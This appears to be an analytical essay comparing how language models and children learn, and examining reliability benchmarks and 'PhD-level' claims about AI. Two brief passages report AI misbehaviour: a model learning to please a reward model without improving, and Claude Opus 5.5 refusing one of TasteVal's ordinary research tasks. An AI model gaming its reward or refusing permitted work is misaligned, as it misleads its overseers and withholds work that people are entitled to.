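*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) finds "striking parallels" between the training of a model and the development of a child, and suggests that the structure of language may force any learner along a similar path. That could well be why simple sentences come before relative clauses. But some of the review's evidence comes from finished models that researchers had told to write like children of various ages. The models wrote more complex sentences when given older ages, but this reflects what they had read about children and isn't evidence of how they themselves learned. Even where the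 learning curves match, a correlation does not establish a common mechanism, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions. A better test would be to change the training and see whether the order of learning changes as the theory predicts.

### Abilities from infancy

The order is closest to reversed for things that babies learn before they can talk. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) used 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages, to test 230 models that accept pictures. In one kind of question, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. People did well at every level. The models did better on abilities from late childhood than on those from infancy, and making a model larger improved the early abilities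 less than the later ones, or not at all.

A model's scores on the early abilities also did not predict its scores on the later abilities that are supposed to depend on them in children. A model that reasons well about machines may therefore lack the concept that hidden objects still exist. However, the test requires more than an infant can do, and a model may fail because it sees badly rather than because it lacks the concept. The results also come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for current ones.

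### What each of them learns from

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that people take in between about 100,000 words a month in homes with little talk and about a million in homes with a lot. The table compares these estimates with the amount of training data used for GPT-3 and Llama 3. The Llama 3 figure comes from Aschenbrenner.

| Learner | Words heard or read, or tokens of training text |
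|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Llama 3 | over 15 trillion |

Llama 3 had about 250,000 times as much language to learn from as the five-year-old from the talkative home, though the comparison is rough because tokens aren't quite words. A person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*.

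Frank considers three explanations of how children learn from so little language. Evolution may have given them a basic understanding of objects and people before they hear a word. They can also see, hear, touch and taste what the words are about. And much of what they hear comes from exchanges with adults, who simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. He adds that some of the gap may come from unequal testing, because children get simple tasks with plenty of help while models get hard ones.

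Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares training a language model to putting a baby in front of a browser that opens random web pages, with technical manuals as likely to come up as children's sites. Putting the easy material first has not helped models, as Frank (2026) points out in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Training on conversation isn't enough either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained on dialogue and then given rewards inspired by child development. Its best version scored 56% on a standard grammar test, where guessing gets 50% and an ordinary small model got 72%.

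The 2026 study by Frank identifies a difference in the learning itself. He fitted a model to repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In it, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If every hour of speech were equally useful, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a fifth between 20 and 24 months, as the hours heard do. The estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds rise about seven to eleven times in those four months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

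GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly a three-year-old's input, had a κ of about 1, meaning they got no better at using that input. Part of the children's acceleration may come from learning to pronounce words, since parents report only what they hear their children say. But pronunciation would have to improve a great deal to account for a difference this large. Frank thinks that children's memory and processing speed mature, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones.

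### Gopnik's argument

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik concludes more generally that models and children are doing different things. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as cultural technologies that, like printing, pass on what people already know. Children also learn by imitation, but they explore too, and discover things nobody has told them.

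Gopnik's group tested children and language models using a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Four-year-olds found the right blocks by trial and error (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The researchers gave language models a written account of what the children had seen and asked them the same questions. Gopnik said that "GPT-3 bombed". The machine was new, so the model had no text about it to imitate. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu concludes that models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't improve on it as a young human can.

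Gopnik still held this view in July 2026, when she published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. She thinks people misunderstand AI because they picture a golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend that comes to life and escapes control. The Templeton Foundation reports that she prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which strangers claim to make soup from a stone but the villagers supply all the real ingredients.

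The experiment with the blocks is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The children could pick up a block and try it, while GPT-3 could only read about what had happened, and it dates from 2020. Some of what children learn doesn't seem to require acting on the world. Scientific American describes a New York University model that learned words from video recorded by a camera on one child's head, without handling anything. Yiu's conclusion has also become too strong, because models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

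They did so after training that involves trial and error, so Gopnik's account fits the first part of a model's training, when it learns to predict text, better than the later part. Her argument still applies to who sets the problem. A child decides to find out what a block does, whereas developers choose both the tasks a model practises and what counts as success.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

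In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on the 15 puzzle by imitation alone, which makes it possible to see exactly where its abilities came from. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides the tiles until they are in order.

Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the gap and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence give the starting board. The rest are the tiles to move, in order, followed by a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and its solutions became the training sentences. The model was a GPT, the same type as the models behind ChatGPT, and it learned only to predict the next symbol.

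Before training, most of the model's moves were impossible. Afterwards, it solved 99.9% of random boards. Tested on 3,000 boards outside its training data, it made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996, solved two by another route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and it was trained on only a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

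The training data explains this. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a million random boards probably won't include an easy one. Every solution passes through an almost solved board near the end, but the training sentences write out only the starting board and then list the moves, so the model almost never saw an easy board written out. It had learned to continue from the harder boards it usually saw, and easy ones were unfamiliar.

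People learning this puzzle can solve the easy boards before the hard ones because difficulty for them depends mostly on the number of steps, whereas for this model it depended on how rare a board was. Someone who knew only the model's score of 99.9% would call it an expert and would not expect it to lose a game that a six-year-old can win.

Bhatia's model could presumably learn the easy boards if someone added them to its training data. Large language models are trained on far more varied material, including easy things, so most of their failures will have a less simple explanation. But things that are easy for people can also be rare in text, because nobody bothers to write them down.

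### Rewards that a computer can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then increases the likelihood of reasoning like that which led to correct answers and reduces the likelihood of the rest. For code, a program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The cycle can repeat millions of times without anyone reading the output.

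This doesn't work nearly as well for a eulogy or a business plan. People have to judge those, which is slow and expensive, and they disagree. Developers can train a second model to predict people's judgments, but the first model may then learn to score well with the second without writing any better.

According to an anonymous set of notes called *Jagged Intelligence*, Andrej Karpathy thinks jaggedness has two main causes. One is that models get very good where a computer can check the answers and stagnate elsewhere. The other is the developers' choice of training data. His example is that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, which he attributes largely to someone at OpenAI having added a lot of chess games to the training data, rather than to scale.

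The order in which models learn probably depends both on which tasks have checkable answers and on which ones developers choose to train on. A program can easily check a count of the objects in a picture it drew, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only reason models have trouble counting. Developers must also decide to train on the task, and they have more reason to do so for programming, which customers pay for. DeepSeek's R1 edited examples worse than V3 did, which is weak evidence that such training can let other abilities lag, since it is only one case.

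People specialise too, but a teenager who spends five years on olympiad problems already has the ordinary abilities of childhood when she starts. A model's abilities are still uneven after training on text, and reinforcement learning then adds particular strengths.

### Learning after release

People keep learning throughout their education, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. The model can still use new information in the prompt, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with the grammar of Kalamang. Frank notes that this ability typically emerges only in models trained on vastly more data than a child receives, while any child can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The model also loses the new information when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies it again.

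An experiment by Feng and Frank suggests how quickly fixed knowledge goes out of date. They trained small models on the speech around one child up to a certain date, then tested them on what other people in that home said later. When the training and test recordings came from the same period, a model predicted the language of the home it was trained on better than that of other homes, by 0.77 bits per word in surprisal. Six to twelve months later, the advantage was about 0.46. By then the child was older and the household was talking about other things. The child had obviously kept learning, while the model's training had ended at the cutoff date.

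The systems of 2026 mostly work around this. They accept much longer prompts than GPT-4 did, and many save notes about a user or a project to read later. Developers also release new versions every few months. For many jobs that may be enough. A file of notes can hold a customer's preferences or why an earlier attempt failed. Notes are less useful for things people learn by practice and can't easily put into words, such as an editor's sense of what a particular writer is trying to say. The children in Frank's study also became better at learning itself, which is another reason to doubt that more notes will be equivalent to growing up.

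An employer who hires a high schooler for the summer expects a more capable worker in August than in June. With a model, the employer may have better notes by August, or a newly trained version. The new version will usually be better at most things, but it won't have learned from the summer's work unless the developer trained it on a record of that work.

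## Elementary questions that the strongest models still miss

Much of the evidence for gaps in basic abilities comes from small or older models. The strongest models of late 2026 have such gaps too, but they answer easy questions correctly so often that asking each one once seldom reveals the gaps. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues therefore gave models each question several times, along with close variants of it. The name is a response to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that test expert knowledge.

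### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They combined these with public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. They used the pilot to identify 23 narrow abilities, such as simple arithmetic, counting objects and obeying an instruction to avoid something, and wrote new questions for each. The final exam includes questions on 20 of these abilities.

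Each new question had to test a single ability and cause at least one error when five models from the first half of 2026 each tried it four times. It also had to meet what Kelly and colleagues call virality criteria: the task is easy to explain, people can do it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model looks absurd. In all, 321 questions qualified. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that every such question in the final exam also had correct answers from at least three of four human raters.

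The final exam has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all. Each family consists of one of these original questions, called the seed, and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. One seed shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a five-word neon sign, and the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

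Kelly and colleagues wanted each question to test one ability, so that a failure would show what had gone wrong. The neon sign question doesn't quite do this. They class it as colour identification, but a model also has to separate the words, find the third letter of each and keep the results in order. A wrong colour in the list could come from any of these steps.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

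For a single prompt, pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, then the chances of at least one success in k attempts and of success in all k are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 97% of the time would have about an 88.5% chance (0.97⁴) of getting four answers out of four right. The chance of getting all four wrong would be 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million, so the model would almost certainly get at least one right.

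The exam applies both measures to families. Family pass^4 is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is the share of families that it solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. Counting variants as well as repetitions makes sense because Faghih and colleagues had found that rewording a question changes a model's answer more often than repeating it does.

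Faisal reports that the models tried each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six attempts is the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct. A model that fails one of the six attempts gets only a third of the credit for that prompt, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts leave out the failure.

### The results

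Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading companies' best models and their faster, cheaper ones. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a family pass^4 of 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%.

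The lenient measure, family pass@4, hardly separates these models. Kelly and colleagues give detailed figures for 12 of them, including the best and the worst on family pass^4, and all 12 had a family pass@4 of at least 98.5%. So even the weakest model could do nearly all of the tasks, but not consistently. Benchmarks that allow several attempts mainly measure ability, not reliability. For a user, pass@4 matters only if someone can tell which of the four answers is right. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the one that works, but someone who asks for a count of mugs four times and gets two different numbers can't tell which is right without counting them.

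Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates also add up in longer jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, a job of 23 steps is more likely than not to include a mistake. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the model never notices and corrects an error, and that each step is about as hard as an exam question.

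### Errors that repeat

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but the exam's results show that they are not. If Astra's errors fell at random, its single-attempt score of 97.8% would give a family pass^4 of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. A model that never failed in 126 families and got about 30% of its answers wrong in the other ten would produce almost exactly Astra's scores.

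Astra would be more reliable than its 97.8% average for some users and less reliable for others. A user whose questions resemble those in the 126 families could rely on it completely, while one whose questions resemble those in the other ten would find it unreliable every day.

Errors cluster because the same weakness affects each attempt. If a model misjudges where something is in a picture, it will probably misjudge it again when it sees the same picture. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from another visual test. One question shows a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. All three models also answered on every attempt that the taut chains on a horse-drawn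 plough were slack.

On questions like these, the models get all three attempts wrong (pass@3 is zero), so asking again is useless, and asking a different company's model would not have helped either. The examples were probably selected as the most striking failures, and at least one is debatable. The correct answer for a traveller in a landscape painting was that he had entered from the bottom edge of the frame, and the models answered "the lower-left side", which some people would accept.

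### Why pictures cause most of the errors

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. The high share of visual errors is partly due to the choice of questions, as Rojas notes, because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. But even if all the remaining errors occurred on text-only prompts, the error rate would still be about twice as high on prompts with images as on those without.

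More time to think had helped models greatly with mathematics, but it helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Li and colleagues had found the same in earlier work, using a test that arranged abilities by the age at which children acquire them. Reasoning models did not differ significantly from ordinary versions on 10 of the 12 abilities, and they did worse on perspective-taking, which means working out what someone else can see. These results would be expected if the models make their errors when taking in the picture, since careful reasoning from a wrong count still gives a wrong answer.

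Li and colleagues' scores also show how widely a single model's abilities could vary. GPT-4o scored 43% on perspective-taking and 97% on questions about using tools, while people averaged 92% on both. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached only 55% on perspective-taking. Both models date from 2024. The human scores come from adults recruited online, so the study can't show at what age a child would match either model.

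Li and colleagues also used a method similar to DeepMind's families, altering the pictures in 45 questions so that the same question had the opposite answer. People did about equally well on both versions, as anyone who understands the questions should, but almost no model did. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests that they were giving the answer that usually goes with such a picture. But telling models which concept a question was about raised their accuracy by more than six percentage points, so they may have had some of the ability they seemed to lack without using it.

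### A visual test that children took

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with children, which Humanity's First Exam lacks. The researchers consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and collected 388 questions across 22 kinds of task that need little language or knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions, and the table compares their scores with those of two leading models of January 2026.

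| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule in a series of patterns | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Solving a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 21% | 16% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| All 22 tasks | 94% | 50% | 34% |

The children, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve, took a shorter version with 20 questions during one 45-minute lesson. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently scored higher, and it was still about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds.

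On these norms, one of the best models of January 2026 had a visual age between three and six. The estimate is loose because the test had only 20 questions, so a gap of 20 percentage points is four answers, and all the children came from one school. It also depends on the choice of puzzles. Morris and colleagues had placed Gemini 3 Pro almost half a standard deviation above the average person on a different set of visual puzzles, so a single age for vision would hide as much variation as a single age for the whole model.

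In one question, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A child would run a finger along each line, but Gemini described the routes in words, lost track at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core with each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think that models lose the exact shapes when they put an image into words, so they also tried image generators, which could draw the answer onto the picture. The best of these solved 18% of a similar set of questions and none of the mazes. Being able to draw was evidently not enough, though this doesn't refute the explanation, because image generators have weaknesses of their own.

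These numbers can't be used to judge the models of December 2026, which are several versions newer. More recent evidence, from Humanity's First Exam, indicates that the best models still make the same kinds of error (losing track of positions, losing track of paths, and miscounting), but at a much lower rate.

### Objections to the exam

The most serious objection is that DeepMind kept a question only if some model had already failed it, so the exam is a collection of known weak points and not a sample of easy questions. Nobody can use it to estimate the general failure rate on easy questions, which is presumably much lower than the rate on this exam. A question could also pass the filter by chance. Five models each attempted a question four times, and even if each of those 20 attempts had a 99% chance of being right, the models would still make at least one error on 18% of questions.

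The filter may have affected the ranking too. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A question that exploits a weakness found only in Gemini models or only in Claude models therefore had twice as many chances to get in as one that exploits a weakness found only in GPT models. If such weaknesses persist from one version to the next, the exam was easier for OpenAI's newer models, which might explain part of Astra's lead. Rojas (2026) observes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the ranking also depends on how much reasoning each model does before it answers.

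A defender can reply that an exam of this kind is meant to find weaknesses, much as engineers test a bridge at the joints most likely to fail, so its questions don't need to be representative. Someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised should know that even the best models occasionally fail at some simple tasks. That defense seems right, as long as nobody quotes the 92.4% as a model's reliability in daily use.

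People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than any of the top five models, even though the exam's questions are supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The rule that at least three of the four raters had to be right raised their average. If the figure refers to the final seeds, more than a third of them had a wrong answer from one of the four.

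Nobody seems to have given people the stricter test. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% on single attempts would give a family pass^4 of 21%, close to the weakest model's score. People would probably do better than that, because a person who has understood one question about mugs will tend to get the next three right, although boredom could cause some errors. Without the experiment, the claim that models are less reliable than people on these questions is a guess. There is better support for the claim that models fail where an observer would not expect it, since DeepMind chose the questions partly for that.

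The best models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly, although DeepMind built the exam from questions that earlier models got wrong. The last objection is therefore that the gap is closing too quickly to matter much. But future versions of the exam may not show whether it has closed. DeepMind is running a public competition until 15 December 2026, with prizes worth $50,000, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and it plans to use them to update the exam. If it adds such questions as fast as models learn to answer the old ones, models will always miss some. To measure progress, DeepMind would have to keep scoring new models on the original 544 prompts. It has kept 432 of them private, which should at least prevent companies from training on those answers.

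### A stage for a system that nearly always passes

Failures as rare as these would barely affect a mental age measured by Binet and Simon's method. A model that passes 97.8% of the tests for a certain age would pass all five about 89% of the time. Otherwise it would probably miss one, which would lower its mental age by a fifth of a year. This scoring was sensible for children, because a child who misses an easy question has usually lost concentration, and the examiner still learns roughly what the child can do.

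The result is quite different if reaching a stage requires reliability. Suppose a model reaches the stage of elementary questions when it solves 95% of the families. All 12 models with detailed figures have reached it by family pass@4, including one that got all 16 answers right in fewer than a fifth of the families, but none of the 18 models has reached it by family pass^4. If the threshold is lowered to 90%, Astra reaches the stage by family pass^4 and Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't, though both answer at least 96% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt.

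A claim that a model has "mastered" elementary school has no definite meaning unless it specifies how many attempts count and how many must succeed. Teachers seldom need to specify this for a pupil, because they assume that a ten-year-old who can count the mugs in a picture can also count them tomorrow, or count cups instead.

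## "PhD-level" models, the tests behind the claim and the record to late 2026

Companies that sell language models have shown more interest in comparing them to people with PhDs than to elementary school students. In June 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in about a year and a half. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, placed the older models at higher levels than Murati had. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports him saying that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, while GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in any topic. A month earlier, Elon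 Musk had called the latest version of Grok, his company's chatbot, "better than PhD level in everything".

| | Murati, June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Toddler | Elementary schooler | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high schooler | Smart high schooler | College student |
| Newest or next model | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD or expert | PhD-level expert in any topic |

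If a toddler is two and a high school student is 16, two executives of the same company placed the same model 14 years apart. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also varies, from about 15 years for Murati to nine for Aschenbrenner, if GPT-3 is eight, and four for Altman. All three put the models in the same order, as any benchmark would have.

None of them gave GPT-3 a test with age norms, so nobody can say who was right. Altman was describing how a conversation felt, and GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs, which no toddler can do. Someone who focused on its mistakes could easily have chosen a much younger age.

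Altman's claim was also much broader than Murati's. Murati limited hers to specific tasks, and the host university's report of her talk, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), repeats the limit. Her claim means little until someone names the tasks, but then it is fairly easy to check. Altman's claim covers any topic, so a single topic on which GPT-5 was clearly worse than an expert would refute it.

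### GPQA

In *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a column in Dartmouth's student newspaper, Elliott wished the moderator had asked Murati what "PhD-level intelligence" means. Elliott's own answer was that it means a higher score on 448 "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions.

Those questions make up GPQA, the science benchmark that Aschenbrenner expected models to beat within a generation or two. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them to be so hard that non-specialists would get them wrong even after searching the web. Companies usually report scores on a subset called Diamond, which insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes as the 198 questions that the expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts missed.

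| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Graduate students outside their field, using Google | about 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | about 60% |
| PhD-level experts | 69.7% |
| Graduate students in their own field, using Google | about 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 96.0% |

The graduate student figures come from 4o4-ai's summary of an essay by Ethan Mollick, the expert figure from insidejob, and the Astra figure from OpenAI. The rows don't all use the same set of questions, so small differences between them mean little. Aschenbrenner put the experts at about 80%, not 70%, but his forecast came true by either standard.

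The score of 34% is only nine points better than guessing among four options, and it shows how narrow a doctorate is. Suppose the test had equal parts of biology, physics and chemistry. A physicist who got 70% in physics and 34% in each of the other two would average 46%. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than that in 2024, but it still did worse than specialists in their own subjects. Whether a model is above PhD level on this test can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one expert across all three subjects or with a specialist in each.

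GPQA is no longer very useful for measuring the best models. A score of 96.0% on Diamond means about 190 right answers out of 198, and some of the eight misses may be due to faulty questions. OpenAI lists six models from three companies, and the best and worst of them are 3.4 points apart, or about seven questions.

Even a perfect GPQA score would not measure most of what a doctorate certifies. Each question has one right answer, known to its author, and the test-taker only has to recognise it. A doctoral student has to find a question that nobody has answered, work on it for years, decide which results to trust and defend the conclusion to examiners. The nearest human equivalent to GPQA is the qualifying exam that American doctoral students take before most of their research. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in 2024 that the next generation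 of models would probably pass such exams, which is a more exact forecast than calling them "PhD-level".

### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense in September 2025. According to Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, he said that models had some PhD-level capabilities but were not capable in general. He said a chatbot could still make simple mistakes in high school mathematics or counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way, and that models lacked a great scientist's ability to notice a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. Hassabis was criticising a competitor, and Tangermann points out that Google's own models had much the same faults.

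People with PhDs make silly mistakes too, and a doctorate in history doesn't guarantee any skill in mathematics, as a defender of Altman could point out. But a historian's colleagues know roughly where the historian's competence ends, and the historian usually does too. GPT-5's users had no such guide to the model's limits, and the phrase "any topic" implied that they didn't need one.

Simple mistakes have become much rarer since then, though Humanity's First Exam shows that models still make them. The other half of the objection, about originality, has held up better. In January 2026, Hassabis said that models had begun to settle conjectures but would also have to come up with important new ones, which he considered much harder (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

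Hassabis has proposed a test of this. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff would prevent the system from recalling the answer, as current models could, because their training data are full of general relativity. A pass would be extraordinary evidence of originality, but a failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on. A failure also wouldn't show whether the system was at PhD level, since almost every physicist of 1911 failed to find the theory too.

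### Theorems

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence for a level above the doctorate. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, even in this tier.

Astra has also helped to prove new theorems. Prime numbers become rarer as they get larger, but mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. That bound was the best known for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Part of that bound had not been improved for more than 80 years.

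The most famous result also concerns primes. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by more than a constant times √x · log x. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers.

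Very few people with doctorates could have proved any of this, so "PhD-level" understates Claude's part in it. But Claude worked with a mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

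The proof would also be unusual as a thesis because nobody can read it. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up on an "unreadable travesty of slop" of more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't know why in any form they could teach. Examiners would normally expect a candidate to explain the main idea in an afternoon. People who can find a proof can usually explain it too, which is why one degree can certify both abilities.

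### Designing experiments

In most sciences, no program can check whether a result is right, and researchers have to judge which experiments are worth their time and money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this judgment research taste. It divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting a model to a new purpose. The model being tested acts as the researcher and only describes experiments in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them the same coding assistant and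 limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard for that task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in the full 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and a run with a human expert cost $9,123.

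This is a much better basis for an expert label than GPQA, because the humans were specialists doing the same work under the same conditions. But the result is an average, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that a model's multipliers on separate tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so a model can be far ahead of the experts on one task and far behind on another. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from the other seven.

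The tasks were also tidier than most research, because the model could check its score as it worked, whereas researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks to find out how much this mattered, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. It also doesn't show that Opus 5.0 would do worse than the experts without a visible score, because they never tried the tasks that way.

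Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Doctoral students in experimental subjects learn to do so early, and a supervisor would be alarmed if a student near the end of a PhD didn't. Yet Fable 5.1's estimated multiplier was 1.68, so it seems to have compensated in other ways.

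Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI labeller sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result does not clearly support Hassabis. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component substantially. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not need it.

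### Choosing what to study

Researchers have had less success measuring the missing part of taste. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics. AI models and doctoral candidates then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a well-known paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisors. Without knowing which was which, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

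GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. From January 2026 on, nearly all the new models produced designs that beat Snyder's more than half the time, mainly because they had begun to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history separates cause from effect. But the graders mostly thought Snyder had asked better questions.

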